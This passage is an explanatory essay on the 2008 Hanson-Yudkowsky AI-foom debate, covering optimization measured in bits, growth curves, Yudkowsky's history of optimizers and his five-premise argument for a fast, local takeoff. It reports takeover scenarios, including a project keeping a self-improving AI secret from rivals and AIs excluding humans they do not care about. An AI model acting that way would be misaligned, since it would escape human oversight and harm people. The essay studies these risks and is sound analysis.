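# Earth's history as a succession of optimization processes, and the argument from it to an abrupt AI takeoff

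## The 2008 debate and the terms it uses

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky publicly debated what would happen once machines could take over the work of improving machines. Yudkowsky described the history of life and humanity as a succession of optimizers, first natural selection and then human brains with their culture, and he expected a self-redesigning AI to break sharply with everything before it. Hanson divided the same history into a few growth modes, long periods in which total human capacity grew at a roughly steady rate, and he expected the next speedup to spread across the world economy. Participants and readers call the exchange the AI-foom debate, where "foom" refers to an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.

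The two shared a blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson taught economics at George Mason University. He had trained in physics and philosophy, then worked for nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and he worked there on "Friendly AI", the problem of giving a very powerful AI values that would be good for people.

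Hanson began the debate in June 2008 with an article and several posts on long-run growth. Yudkowsky answered on 23 June with "Optimization and the Singularity", which he wrote hurriedly as a "down payment" on a fuller argument. Hanson replied the same day in "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism", objecting that the historical speedups did not match the changes Yudkowsky thought most important. When they talked at a conference in Oxford, Hanson proposed checking Yudkowsky's theory against past growth curves. Yudkowsky later admitted that he had never thought of this.

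The main series of posts ran from 12 November to mid-December, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools improve one another until the company can take over most industries, and asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had any chance. Yudkowsky preferred to build up his view of history step by step. Hanson lost patience with this more than once, and on 10 December he published "What Core Argument?". In June 2011 they debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The audience favored Yudkowsky's side by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson's by 33 to 32 after it. MIRI collected the posts, their comments on them and a transcript of the live debate in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), where the June 2008 post appears as "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion".

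The idea in dispute came from the statistician I. J. Good, and Yudkowsky said it was not his own when Hanson seemed to credit him with it. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Hanson complained that previous descriptions of the process had been "pretty hand-wavy" compared with the detail that economists usually work out when they argue about growth.

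### Optimization, counted in bits

Yudkowsky's central term is *optimization process*, which means anything that reliably hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. The possibilities may be futures, as when a person plans a journey, or designs, as when an engineer invents something. His example is a car. If its parts were put together at random, the result would almost certainly not work even as a cart. For someone who wants to travel, a working car is therefore a very improbable arrangement of its parts, and an optimizer is whatever can produce such improbable results. "Improbable" here always means unlikely to result from random choice, so the term still applies to cars where factories make them common.

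Natural selection fits the definition as well as an engineer does, because it produces organisms that replicate far better than anything a random string of DNA would yield. Yudkowsky called this an approximation, because neither evolution nor any human being has fully consistent preferences. According to his *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he had arrived at the concept while writing a science-fiction story about a physical effect that narrowed the range of possible outcomes without thinking or evolving. The effect gave him a third case to generalize from, alongside human intelligence and natural selection. He distrusted the more common phrase "achieving goals" because the word "goal" makes people imagine an agent that wants something.

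In late October 2008, shortly before the main debate, Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* put a number on the idea. Rank every possible outcome from worst to best. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one that actually came about, and divide by the total; that is the chance that a random pick would have done as well. The optimization, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of one over that chance:

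bits = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

A result that one in two random picks would match represents 1 bit of optimization. Each further bit halves that fraction, so one in 1,024 is 10 bits and one in a trillion is about 40, since 2^40 is roughly 1.1 trillion. Yudkowsky used this scale to describe the universe before life, when nothing searched and results arose by chance. An observer would have had to look through about a trillion samples to find something with 40 bits of optimization. Something with 1,000 bits would not have turned up anywhere, because the odds against it are a number more than three hundred digits long.

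The figure depends on whose preferences rank the outcomes and on what counts as the unoptimized case. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, specifies the unoptimized case with a default distribution, meaning the outcomes to expect if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. The figure does not measure effort. One commenter pointed out in 2008 that it leaves out how many trials the optimizer needed, and Hanson asked how optimization power differed from wealth, which also lets people reach unlikely ends. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with a raw count of bits. He reserved the word "intelligence" for optimization that is efficient and works across many domains, which excludes Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, because it could only play chess.

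Applying the concept to history raises a more serious difficulty. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can calculate the number for most real problems. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a technical report on the same questions, he also granted that the narrowness of the target does not correspond very directly to most of what historians can observe. Hanson worked with population and resource use, which leave better records. The two men were therefore graphing different quantities, and much of their disagreement is about how far anyone can infer one from the other.

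### Growth curves

The *doubling time* of a quantity is the time it takes to double. Doubling times make it easy to compare growth in things as different as brains and economies, and to distinguish three kinds of growth curve.

Yudkowsky illustrated linear and exponential growth with a bond. An investor who holds one bond and sets the interest aside collects the same sum every year, so her total earnings rise in a straight line, which is *linear* growth. If she buys more bonds with the interest, each year's gain is proportional to what she already holds, and the growth is *exponential*. If y is the total and m is a constant, the rate of change is m in the linear case and m × y in the exponential one. In *hyperbolic* growth, the gain rises faster than in proportion to the total, for instance with its square, so the percentage growth rate increases as the total does.

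The table starts all three at a size of 1 and lets each double in the first year.

| Size reached | Linear: adds 1 every year | Exponential: doubles every year | Hyperbolic: each doubling takes half as long as the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 4 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 8 | 7 years | 3 years | 1.75 years |
| 16 | 15 years | 4 years | 1.875 years |
| 1,024 | 1,023 years | 10 years | 1.998 years |

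Doubling time lengthens under linear growth and stays constant under exponential growth. An exponential curve looks ever steeper on an ordinary graph, although its annual percentage growth rate stays the same. The hyperbolic column does not go past two years because the formula reaches infinity at that point. No physical quantity can become infinite, so a real process that grows hyperbolically must eventually leave the curve. Yudkowsky once wrote an even steeper equation, in which the rate of change is e to the power y, to suggest what might happen when improving computers do the research on computers. He added that he did not mean it literally, and he expected the laws of physics to impose limits, though very high ones by the standard of human brains.

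### Fast and local

*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. A "hard" takeoff is very fast, and a "soft" takeoff is gradual. In the debate, "FOOM" means a hard takeoff driven by self-improvement.

An abrupt takeoff can mean a fast one or a local one, and neither implies the other. In a fast takeoff, capability or output grows enormously in a short time. In a local takeoff, one project or system outgrows the rest of the world. If the world economy began to double every month while thousands of firms traded improvements with one another, the takeoff would be fast but not local. One company slowly outgrowing all the others over a century would be a local takeoff, but not a fast one.

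Yudkowsky expected a takeoff that was both fast and local. Hanson doubted the locality much more than the speed, since he thought the next growth mode might well have a doubling time between a week and a month. At the end of the 2011 debate, he agreed that growth could be very quick but said, "The issue is, how local will it be?" The motion concerned how large a fraction of their new world the first movers in an intelligence explosion would control, compared with the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions. The distinction between speed and locality had also come up on the first day of the 2008 debate, 23 June, when Yudkowsky set aside as "a separate topic" whether a self-improving AI would need to cooperate with a society of equals. Hanson noted in his reply that he had so far heard nothing about how unequal the transition would be.

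Hanson and Yudkowsky sometimes disagreed less about speed than their rhetoric suggested. In December Hanson took Yudkowsky to be predicting growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude within about a week, which he put at sixty doublings, or one about every three hours. Yudkowsky answered that this did not sound right, except perhaps for the tail end, after the AI had acquired molecular nanotechnology. He pictured some years of work to bring an AI to the critical point, and he wrote the next day that his argument would still hold if the FOOM took two years. Hanson replied that if others could see the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky responded that he still meant a local FOOM, in which one project stays ahead of the others, and that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

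In "Friendliness Factors", posted on 16 November, Hanson tried to list what would decide how far one AI project could get ahead of the others. He treated the projects like firms racing to build the next lawn mower or cell phone. He said the winner's lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and when early wins help a firm win again. It shrinks when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when they need one another's products. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He also said the post should have been titled "Local vs. Global Takeoff", because he used "Friendly" to describe an AI's values, not its lead over rivals. By 7 December Hanson was calling locality "the real sticking point".

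The non-local version could also be dangerous. Yudkowsky argued in response that it is much easier to show that AIs will not race ahead of each other than to show that AIs as a group will not race ahead of humans. He thought that if AIs did race ahead of humans and did not care about them, the AIs would gain by excluding them. Hanson disagreed. He argued that AIs would depend on property rights and similar institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to threaten those institutions by exterminating humans.

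### Points of agreement and the opening odds

On 18 November, in "Setting the Stage", Hanson listed the points on which he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed. Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and would more likely than not arrive within a century, even if progress so far did not strongly suggest that it would arrive in the next few decades. Programmers might write it directly, using a few big insights and many small ones, or they might create it by emulation, which means scanning a particular human brain and running a copy of it as software. Some people should be working on how to make such machines friendly. Mathematics and deep insights can be powerful compared with fitting trends or drawing crude analogies, and long-term historical trends are suggestive about the future "but not strongly so".

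They differed modestly over how machine intelligence would be achieved. Hanson thought brain emulation would probably succeed first, in about two to six decades, while Yudkowsky thought direct coding was more likely to. The strongest AI systems of 2026 fit neither description well, because they are large neural networks that engineers train on large amounts of data.

Hanson thought his largest disagreement with Yudkowsky was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning" go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1 percent and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10 percent. In the reply that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky corrects only the credit for the idea, which he gives to Good, and does not dispute the figure. The 10 percent is still Hanson's reading of Yudkowsky's view, and it gives only a lower bound.

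These odds are for a fast, local event that comes without warning and involves a hand-coded AI. Someone could agree with Hanson's 1 percent and still think a very rapid worldwide speedup likely. Hanson was also uncertain of his own extrapolation. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the historical series of growth modes failed to continue, Hanson gave that a probability of between a quarter and a half, "only one or two bits of surprise". In December he told Yudkowsky that someone should be planning for a suddenly all-powerful AI even if the chance was rather small, but he objected that people who overestimated the chance would neglect other important scenarios.

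## Yudkowsky's history: from the first replicator to human culture

Yudkowsky set out the framework for his history in a June 2008 essay, *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, and filled in the stages in a series of posts that November. He began the series with the distant past because he thought disagreements about it might be easier to settle than disagreements about the future. Hanson found nothing important to dispute in the first post. He thought life had more likely than not begun before the Earth existed, but said this hardly mattered. Yudkowsky replied that he had expected an argument over interpretation or emphasis, not over the events.

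### From chance to search

In Yudkowsky's telling, not much happened for nine billion years after the Big Bang. How common any kind of thing was depended on how easily it formed by accident and how long it lasted. A star that burned unusually long passed nothing on to later stars. Each new star was a random draw, and even patterns that had failed could be drawn again. The universe had plenty of hydrogen but, he wrote in "The First World Takeover", it lacked *cumulative search*, in which new attempts build on the best results so far.

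Some events did make others more likely. Stars led to planets, and planets led to pools where the building blocks of life could form. Eventually one of these chains of events led to something that produced more of itself. Yudkowsky left open what it was. It may have been a few dozen bases of RNA (a relative of DNA that can both carry information and speed up chemical reactions), a crystal in clay, or a ring of chemicals in which each helps the next to form.

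He used invented numbers to show what the copying did. Suppose that the first replicator had a probability of 10^-30 of forming by accident, and that it then made 10^10 copies of itself. Someone who inspected things at random, on all the planets with tidal pools, would now come across the pattern ten billion times as often:

10^-30 × 10^10 = 10^-20

About 33 doublings would produce that many copies. But they would all have the same design, and copying alone would not turn a simple molecule into something as complex as a squirrel.

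Yudkowsky thought it mattered far more that some of the copies contained errors. Each faulty copy has a slightly different design. Many of these designs are worse, but now and then one replicates better and leaves more copies. New errors in those copies then produce variations on the improved design. Repeated many times, this process can reach designs that would practically never form in one step by chance.

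The copies still matter as the material that carries out the search, but Yudkowsky argued that their quantity is only a way of keeping score. He imagined a small device that could predict how well any pattern would replicate and would search more among patterns similar to the good ones. It would discover the same designs as evolution without building tons of organisms. He also imagined replacing a few tons of early replicators with a few dozen modern cells. The mass of living things would fall, yet life would have jumped forward by billions of years, and he expected the lost mass to return in "a handful of easy doublings". This understates the number, because a bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram and a few dozen of them would need more than fifty doublings, but at one doubling a day that would take only about two months. The example is important to the debate because by Hanson's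 measures, population and resource use, the swap would have been a disaster.

Chemists now have an estimate to compare with the invented 10^-30. In *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026) describe an RNA strand they found by searching pools of random sequences. It is 45 bases long, which fits Yudkowsky's "few dozen". The strand can build its complementary strand, and can use that as a template to build a copy of itself. So far it has done these only in separate reactions, in ice, with yields of about 0.2 percent after 72 days. The team estimates that roughly one random sequence in 10^16 would have this kind of structure. That is not the probability of life starting, because the strand also needs a supply of ready-made three-base blocks and cannot yet complete the whole cycle. *Brave new RNA world(s)*, a review,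 describes such systems as still far from open-ended evolution.

The same experiments give some idea of what searching near a replicator involves. Only 10.9 percent of the full-length complementary strands were free of errors, so there was plenty of variation. Gianni and colleagues also tested every single-base change and nearly every pair of changes. Most made the strand work less well, but a few seem to have helped. Yudkowsky's argument requires only a few helpful changes, provided copying is accurate enough to preserve them.

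Yudkowsky called the rise of the first replicator a takeover of the world, although the Earth's crust and magma still vastly outweigh all living things. He meant that every organism, including every person, descends from it, and that nothing else on the planet was searching. It had no partners to trade improvements with. An observer who had seen only stars and rocks could not have extrapolated to birds. Yudkowsky admitted that he might have done no better, and might have expected the replicator to fill its tidal pool and stop.

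### Object level, meta level and protected level

Yudkowsky next separated what an optimization process produces from the process itself. The *object level* is what the process optimizes, which before humans meant organisms such as dinosaurs, butterflies and cats. The *meta level* is the structure of the optimizing process. For most of life's history this was natural selection, which in its simplest form is a cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection.

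A cat is far more complicated than that cycle. A biologist can describe the steps of natural selection in a sentence, though working out their consequences takes mathematics. A full description of a cat's anatomy would fill many books. Yudkowsky thought this unsurprising, because billions of years of selection produced the cat, but nothing designed natural selection, which began by accident. He considered it remarkable that such a crude process worked at all. It needs hundreds of generations to achieve anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design, whereas a human programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

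A meta level is a *protected level* if its own products do not rewrite it. Yudkowsky borrowed the idea from computing, where an interpreter is a program that runs other programs. Those programs can change while the interpreter stays the same. He compares genes to the programs and natural selection to the interpreter. Selection changes the genes of cats, but those genes generally do not change how selection works.

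Progress can speed up even when the meta level stays fixed, because one adaptation makes others possible. Yudkowsky compared this to a search that jumps from island to island. Although "the jumper doesn't change its legs", it finds better islands over time because good islands tend to lie near even better ones.

### Cells, DNA and sex

A few products of evolution did change the process. Yudkowsky's standard example is sex, which added mating and recombination to the cycle, so offspring could combine genes from two parents. He expected sex to help new adaptations replace old ones faster and to let selection maintain more complexity against the damage from mutations. He thought such changes were powerful because the original process was so inefficient. He wrote that, as ideas, they were no better than what a good programmer would think of in the first ten minutes of planning a system.

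In *Life's Story Continues*, Yudkowsky went through Hanson's list of dramatic events in the fossil record and added DNA and the growth of brains.

| Event | What it changed, according to Yudkowsky | Did it change selection itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | Gave a group of genes a common fate and kept the products of their chemistry in one place | A matter of taste, but yes if sex counts |
| DNA | Separated the storage of information from chemical work, and made copying more accurate | Yes, through the better copying |
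| Bacteria in filaments; single cells with a nucleus | Little of interest | No |
| Sex | Mixed genes from different parents | Yes |
| Many-celled animals | Let cells with the same genes specialize | No |
| Brains before humans | Made animals more sophisticated | No |

Yudkowsky had trouble applying his categories almost at once. Cells left the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection largely unchanged, and most of their effect came from the new designs they made possible. DNA also opened up a huge range of designs. Yudkowsky wondered whether any change that drastic should count as a change to the meta level, then remarked that his abstractions were "already breaking down". If an innovation can become "meta" just by making enough new designs reachable, the boundary between the levels is partly a matter of degree. That weakens any argument that relies on a future change to the meta level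 differing in kind from everything before it.

Readers found other problems. One asked how Yudkowsky knew what cells were for, since a membrane also speeds up reactions by keeping chemicals from drifting apart. Someone replied that this was probably the immediate advantage, but that cells also sped up evolution as a side effect, by solving a conflict between selfish and cooperating genes. Another reader defended cells with a nucleus, which Yudkowsky had dismissed with "Meh, so what". Their mitochondria supply enough energy to support much larger genomes, the reader argued, so these cells increased both the pace of evolution and the range of designs it could reach. By Yudkowsky's own standards, he should have considered them more carefully.

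Yudkowsky argued that evolution so rarely improves itself because selection has no foresight. A change that would speed up evolution a thousand generations later will disappear unless it also gives its carriers an advantage within the next generation or two. This is why biologists cannot explain the origin of sex just by pointing out that it makes evolution faster. Yudkowsky concluded that better versions of evolution may well have been possible, and that their absence is no sign that improving an optimizer is difficult or useless. One commenter thought he had overstated the point, because parasites adapt quickly to their hosts, so parents whose offspring vary more can gain an advantage right away. In that case, selection favors faster evolution for short-term reasons.

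### Brains that accumulate

Animal brains are optimizers too, but for hundreds of millions of years they had little effect of their own. What a cat learns during its life is lost when it dies. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither animal worked out how to do so, and neither could learn to build what the other builds. Yudkowsky concluded that these brains lacked *generality*, the ability to produce many different kinds of things, and *accumulation*, the ability to build on earlier results. Natural selection had both, so it remained the only important optimizer on the planet.

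Human brains also acquired both. People make an enormous variety of things in far less time than evolution would need, and language and later writing let each generation start from what the previous one knew. In "Surprised by Brains", Yudkowsky presented this transition as a dialogue between two observers who have never seen intelligence. The skeptic supposes that brains might be 50 percent faster than natural selection. The believer guesses a thousand times faster and seems reckless, yet even his predictions fall far short of what humans went on to do. Yudkowsky guessed that a series of improvements, each leading to the next, separated human brains from those of chimpanzees.

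The believer struggles to explain why brains should be so fast, and finally offers "abstraction". Natural selection tests a design only by the offspring it leaves, whereas a person can use a few examples to predict the results of many untried designs. In "Cascades, Cycles, Insight", Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with imaginary creatures that evolve arithmetic. They first evolve the ability to add five to things, and later a separate ability to add six to odd numbers. After enough of these special cases, a general ability to add would bring them no advantage, so they never evolve it. A person who understands addition can skip the special cases. Yudkowsky acknowledged that evolution has made a few discoveries of comparable breadth. The ribosome, the part of the cell that assembles proteins, could make a far wider range of proteins than its first users needed.

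In human culture, tools, theories and institutions are the object level, and the brain is the protected meta level. Discoveries lead to further discoveries, but the people who make them have a prefrontal cortex, a temporal cortex and a cerebellum like those of the first farmers. Yudkowsky counted writing and science as rare inventions that improve how people think, much as sex improved how selection works, but he thought their effect on the brain itself was shallow. The first person to discover Bayes's theorem, the mathematical rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, did not start to reason by it as a result. Yudkowsky added that no training can turn a randomly chosen person into Albert Einstein, and that advising chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would achieve nothing.

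In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky stated more precisely that farming, science and computers brought all their gains without enabling anyone to enlarge their brain, speed up their neurons or improve the basic algorithms of their neural circuits. This version is easier to defend than the claim that the brain has stayed untouched. In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) identify five types of brain architecture in animals and call the human type *reflection*, because the human brain can modify how it routes information while carrying out a task. On their account, people do rewrite part of the process that does their thinking. They do so within limits set by their genes and can pass on the results only by teaching.

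### Optimization velocity and the case of farming

The levels alone do not determine how fast a search makes progress, which Yudkowsky called its *optimization velocity*. For evolution, he would have measured this by how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change. He divided the causes of velocity into three:

- The *slope* is how good the nearby options are and how easily the search can find them.
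- The *resources* are what the search has to work with, such as the number of organisms in a population or the computing power available to a program.
- The *efficiency* is how much searching the optimizer gets out of given resources, which depends on its structure.

Changes to the meta level mainly affect efficiency, but an object-level invention can still increase velocity by adding resources or by leading to a region with better options. For example, if an adaptation lets a species get more food from the same land, the population grows, more mutations occur in each generation, and evolution may speed up.

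Yudkowsky guessed, without doing the calculation, that the speed of evolution would rise only with the logarithm of population size. He assumed that the values of favorable mutations follow an exponential distribution, in which large benefits are much rarer than small ones. Under that assumption, the best of n favorable mutations is on average about ln n + 0.58 times as valuable as an average one. The best of 1,000 is worth about 7.5 average mutations and the best of 100,000 about 12.1, so having a hundred times as many mutations makes the best one only about 1.6 times as valuable. Once a population is large enough to try every nearby mutation in each generation, adding members does not speed up evolution any further.

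This formula describes the speed at one moment. If the population stays the same size and each improvement leads to options as good as the last, total progress is linear. Progress is faster than linear if, for example, having more genes or knowledge creates more opportunities for improvement. Yudkowsky pointed out that this can produce exponential growth while the optimizer stays the same.

Farming is the best test of how Yudkowsky used these ideas, partly because it had never occurred to him as a major innovation before Hanson brought it up. Yudkowsky said this showed how differently the two of them looked at history. He then argued in a comment that the discovery that seeds grow into plants had no direct significance for optimization. He called it an object-level trick, which people found using the language and foresight that evolution had already given them.

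Farming then increased the resources, as some regions went from well-fed hunter-gatherers to a hundred times as many poorly fed farmers. Many more brains were at work, though each was perhaps slightly worse than before. Yudkowsky allowed that farming might have affected the meta level in this way. He did not think that a hundred times as many people produced a hundred times as much useful thought, especially before writing could spread their ideas. That fits his guess about evolving populations, although he never claimed that the same logarithm applies to human minds.

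Yudkowsky thought farming mattered mostly because it made specialists and writing possible. As farmers became more skilled they produced surpluses, which tax collectors took, and these supported governments, cities and people who could specialize because they did not farm. He thought that one person who spends a lifetime on a subject contributes more than a hundred farmers who each consider it now and then, so specialization gets more done with the same number of brains. Settled life also led to regular trade, trade required records of debts, and he believed those records led to writing. Hanson thought it implausible that writing had been the main cause of the faster growth that came with farming.

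Because of examples like this one, Yudkowsky rejected Hanson's summary of his view as "meta-level determinism". He saw hardly any change to the meta level between the first many-celled animals that reproduced sexually and the first humans, although animals and their brains developed a great deal. Since changes to the meta level are rare, he expected most of what historians and biologists observe to reflect the slope, with one innovation leading to the next. He wrote that his theory also allowed a single object-level innovation to have a huge impact. This makes his account more believable but harder to test, because a sudden jump in the record could come from either level. Hanson agreed that meta innovations may well be larger than average, but said that many other features also help to predict how much an innovation matters.

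### Forerunners

Biologists had already been dividing the history of life into a few great changes. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published the best-known scheme, the *major transitions in evolution*, in 1995. They looked mainly for changes in how living things store and pass on information. *Early evolution without a tree of life* lists their eight transitions as the enclosure of replicating molecules in compartments, chromosomes, the system of DNA and proteins, cells with a nucleus, sex, many-celled life, colonies, and human societies. Several of these also appear in Yudkowsky's history. One commenter on *Life's Story Continues*, who had read only one chapter of Szathmáry's work, called him the authority on the subject.

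According to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, critics complained that the eight transitions had no single principle in common. In most of them, things that once replicated independently became parts of a larger whole, such as cells in an animal, but the origin of human language does not fit that pattern. Szathmáry revised the list in 2015 and, as *What are the major transitions?* reports, removed sex, which was Yudkowsky's favorite example of a change to the meta level. The revision shows that the choice of great events depends on what whoever makes the list is looking for. Yudkowsky may still be right about sex, since it can alter how selection works without creating a new kind of individual.

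The philosopher Daniel Dennett came closer to Yudkowsky's treatment of brains. His "tower of generate and test", as Barron and colleagues summarize it, ranks creatures by how they find good behavior. *Darwinian* creatures adapt only through natural selection, *Skinnerian* ones also learn from reward and punishment, *Popperian* ones try out actions in an internal model first, and *Gregorian* ones add language and learning from others. Dennett was already describing evolution and thought as versions of one activity. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry had emphasized that some changes alter how evolution itself works, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by the meta level.

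Yudkowsky's version adds the claim that at every stage the products improved enormously while the process that made them hardly changed, and that the few small changes to that process were enough to begin new epochs. He also extended the sequence to a machine that could redesign the whole process by which it thinks. The biologists did not consider such a machine, and their schemes do not depend on one.

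## Yudkowsky's step from that history to an abrupt takeoff

Yudkowsky concluded from this history that past growth is a poor guide to a machine that can redesign itself. In June 2008 he only sketched the argument. Yudkowsky, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, and several posts over the next two weeks, worked it out in more detail. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Past optimizers worked behind a protected level, which their own products hardly changed.
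2. An AI that understood its own design and could rewrite it would have no such level.
3. Its output would therefore feed back into the optimizer. Each improvement would change how well the AI searched for the next one.
4. Growth with this kind of feedback either stalls, because each improvement leads to too few others, or explodes. A moderate course between the two is very unlikely.
5. There is plenty of room for minds better than human ones, and the search for better minds has not become steeply harder so far. Once an AI is good enough at the work, its progress will therefore explode.

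The fifth premise is necessary because the fourth would still be true if every AI stalled. Yudkowsky supported it mainly by claiming that evolution had no diminishing returns on the way to the human brain.

Yudkowsky qualified the second premise by noting that the computer's machine code would stay fixed at first and the laws of physics would stay fixed permanently. He did not count these as protected levels like those in earlier optimization processes, because neither does any of the searching. A processor, for example, runs whatever search algorithm it is given, good or bad.

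Yudkowsky's conclusion is about the speed of takeoff. On 1 December he defined a "fast" takeoff as one that takes weeks or hours, not years or decades. He wrote in the same post that he had not yet dealt with locality, for which he had a separate argument.

### Five levels and the fold

To show what would feed back into what, Yudkowsky divided the work behind any solved problem into five levels. He called the boundaries "semi-arbitrary".

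| Level | In human history | In a self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive: whatever designs the mind | Natural selection | The programmers, and later the AI itself |
| Cognitive: the algorithms that do the thinking | The circuits of the brain | The AI's own algorithms |
| Metaknowledge: knowing how to find things out | Science, mathematics | The same |
| Knowledge | How gravity works | The same |
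| Object: particular problems | Building a bridge | Any task, including the redesign of the AI |

A programmer asked to write a chess program draws on what she knows about chess, on general methods for solving programming problems, and on brain circuits that natural selection designed and she cannot inspect. A sufficiently advanced AI could do the job in much the same way, with its programmers in the place of natural selection. If the AI is then asked for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, that is also an object-level task, but the AI uses such an algorithm itself. It can install the better one and do all its later work with a better memory, including its next redesign. Yudkowsky reserved the word *recursion* for this connection from the bottom of the table back to the top.

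In his account of the human record, each level accumulates the work of the levels above it. Under roughly constant selection, brains improved at a steady or slightly rising rate. With roughly constant brains, knowledge then grew exponentially or a little faster. Yudkowsky proposed to take this whole chain and connect its output to its input, which he called folding the graph in on itself. In its simplest form, the *fold* replaces

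y = f(t)

with

dy/dt = f(y).

In the first equation, progress y depends on how long an outside optimizer has worked. In the second, the rate of progress depends on the progress already made. The function f is the same in both because Yudkowsky assumes that the problem is equally hard in both cases and only the source of the work changes.

The second equation is easiest to interpret if y is the work done so far and f(y) is the ability produced by that work. An ability of 3 then means the system does three years of the old optimizer's work in one year. Yudkowsky used the symbols this way when he wrote about chip researchers, but elsewhere he used y for the results themselves.

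In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Hanson struggled to work out what "recursion" meant. He suggested accelerating growth, or a loop in which several things each help the next to grow, and pointed out that such loops do not always accelerate. Yudkowsky said it meant neither, and defined recursion as the difference between two versions of a system, one with the fold and one without. Hanson asked how anything could then be "not recursive enough", as Yudkowsky had said of the computer mouse. Yudkowsky said he had meant a feedback loop strong enough that a change in the output greatly changes the speed of further progress. Hanson replied that he could not see where to draw the line between a great effect and a small one, except in a very simple model.

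Yudkowsky also doubted one of the curves he wanted to fold. In a postscript, he wrote that he had repeated a stock idea from the futurist Ray Kurzweil when he described knowledge as growing exponentially. The production of goods had clearly grown exponentially, but he was not sure it made sense to say that humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all earlier history. If knowledge has grown more slowly than he first assumed, the folded curve is also less steep.

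### A bond, a compiler and a chip factory

Reinvesting bond interest, which turns linear growth into exponential growth, is the simplest example of a fold. Yudkowsky tells a story about a friend who misunderstands this. The friend earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it, until he buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. He thinks he has discovered compound interest because he has used his earnings to raise his earning power, but his total earnings have only changed from 100,000 × t to 100,500 × t, which is still linear. To get exponential growth, he has to keep reinvesting. If he starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent and reinvests 80 percent of the interest, his holdings grow by 4 percent a year and double in about 18 years.

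The story includes a test for whether there is a strong loop from what the friend has earned to what he can earn. Suppose $10,000 falls from the sky. If he invests half of any money he finds, the windfall raises his income from then on, and the loop is strong. If he buys exactly $100 of bonds every year whatever happens, there is no strong loop, because the windfall makes no lasting difference to his income.

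A compiler translates a program from the language in which people write it into code that a machine can run. An optimizing compiler also makes the program run faster, and it can do this to itself. Usually there is only one gain to make, because the faster compiler makes the same changes as the slower one did. Yudkowsky thought of an exception, a compiler that has more possible speedups to try than time to try them. Suppose its first pass over its own code makes it 20 percent faster, so that it gets through 20 percent more of the search in the same time. If the gain is proportional to the amount of searching, the second version is 24 percent faster than the original and the third 24.8 percent faster. Each extra gain is a fifth as large as the one before:

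20 + 4 + 0.8 + 0.16 + … = 20 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 25

The compiler satisfies the third premise because it rewrites the code that does the optimizing, but it never becomes more than 25 percent faster than the original.

For the opposite case, Yudkowsky used Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every 18 months. He applied the name loosely to all the exponential trends in computing. Suppose the chip researchers are brain emulations that run on the chips they design, and that each doubling of speed takes 18 months of their own time. The first doubling takes 18 calendar months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes 9 months, the third 4.5, and so on:

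18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky wrote that the researchers' speed becomes infinite after three years, but the equation he gave beside that figure, dy/dt = e^y, describes a speed that rises smoothly. The researchers would then benefit from every small gain at once instead of waiting for the next doubling, and their speed would reach infinity after 18 ÷ ln 2 months, or about 26 months.

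He did not believe either version. Besides the physical limits, the researchers would need sensors, robots and factories that speed up along with them. He also thought the example left out the most interesting possibility, minds that are better and not just faster. He used it to show what the fold does to an irregular curve. If human researchers would have made no progress on chips between 2020 and 2030, the emulated researchers would also experience ten years without progress. But if they were already running 64 times as fast as people, those ten years would take about eight weeks of calendar time.

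The compiler and the chip factory differ in how hard the next improvement is. Yudkowsky assumed that every doubling of chip speed takes the researchers the same amount of work. If each doubling took twice as much work as the last, the researchers' extra speed would only offset the extra work, so doublings would keep arriving every 18 months and growth would be an ordinary exponential. If each took three times as much work as the last, doublings would arrive more and more slowly. All three cases contain the same feedback loop, so the loop alone does not produce an explosion.

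### The chain reaction and EURISKO

Yudkowsky borrowed a number from nuclear physics to express this difference. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of them split other atoms. Physicists write k for the average number of neutrons from one split atom that go on to split another. For an AI, k is the average number of further improvements that one improvement sets off. If k stays constant and below 1, a single improvement eventually leads to 1 ÷ (1 − k) improvements, counting itself. The compiler has a k of 0.2, so the total is 1.25. With a k of 0.9994, the process stops after about 1,667 improvements, and with a k of 1.0006 it never stops.

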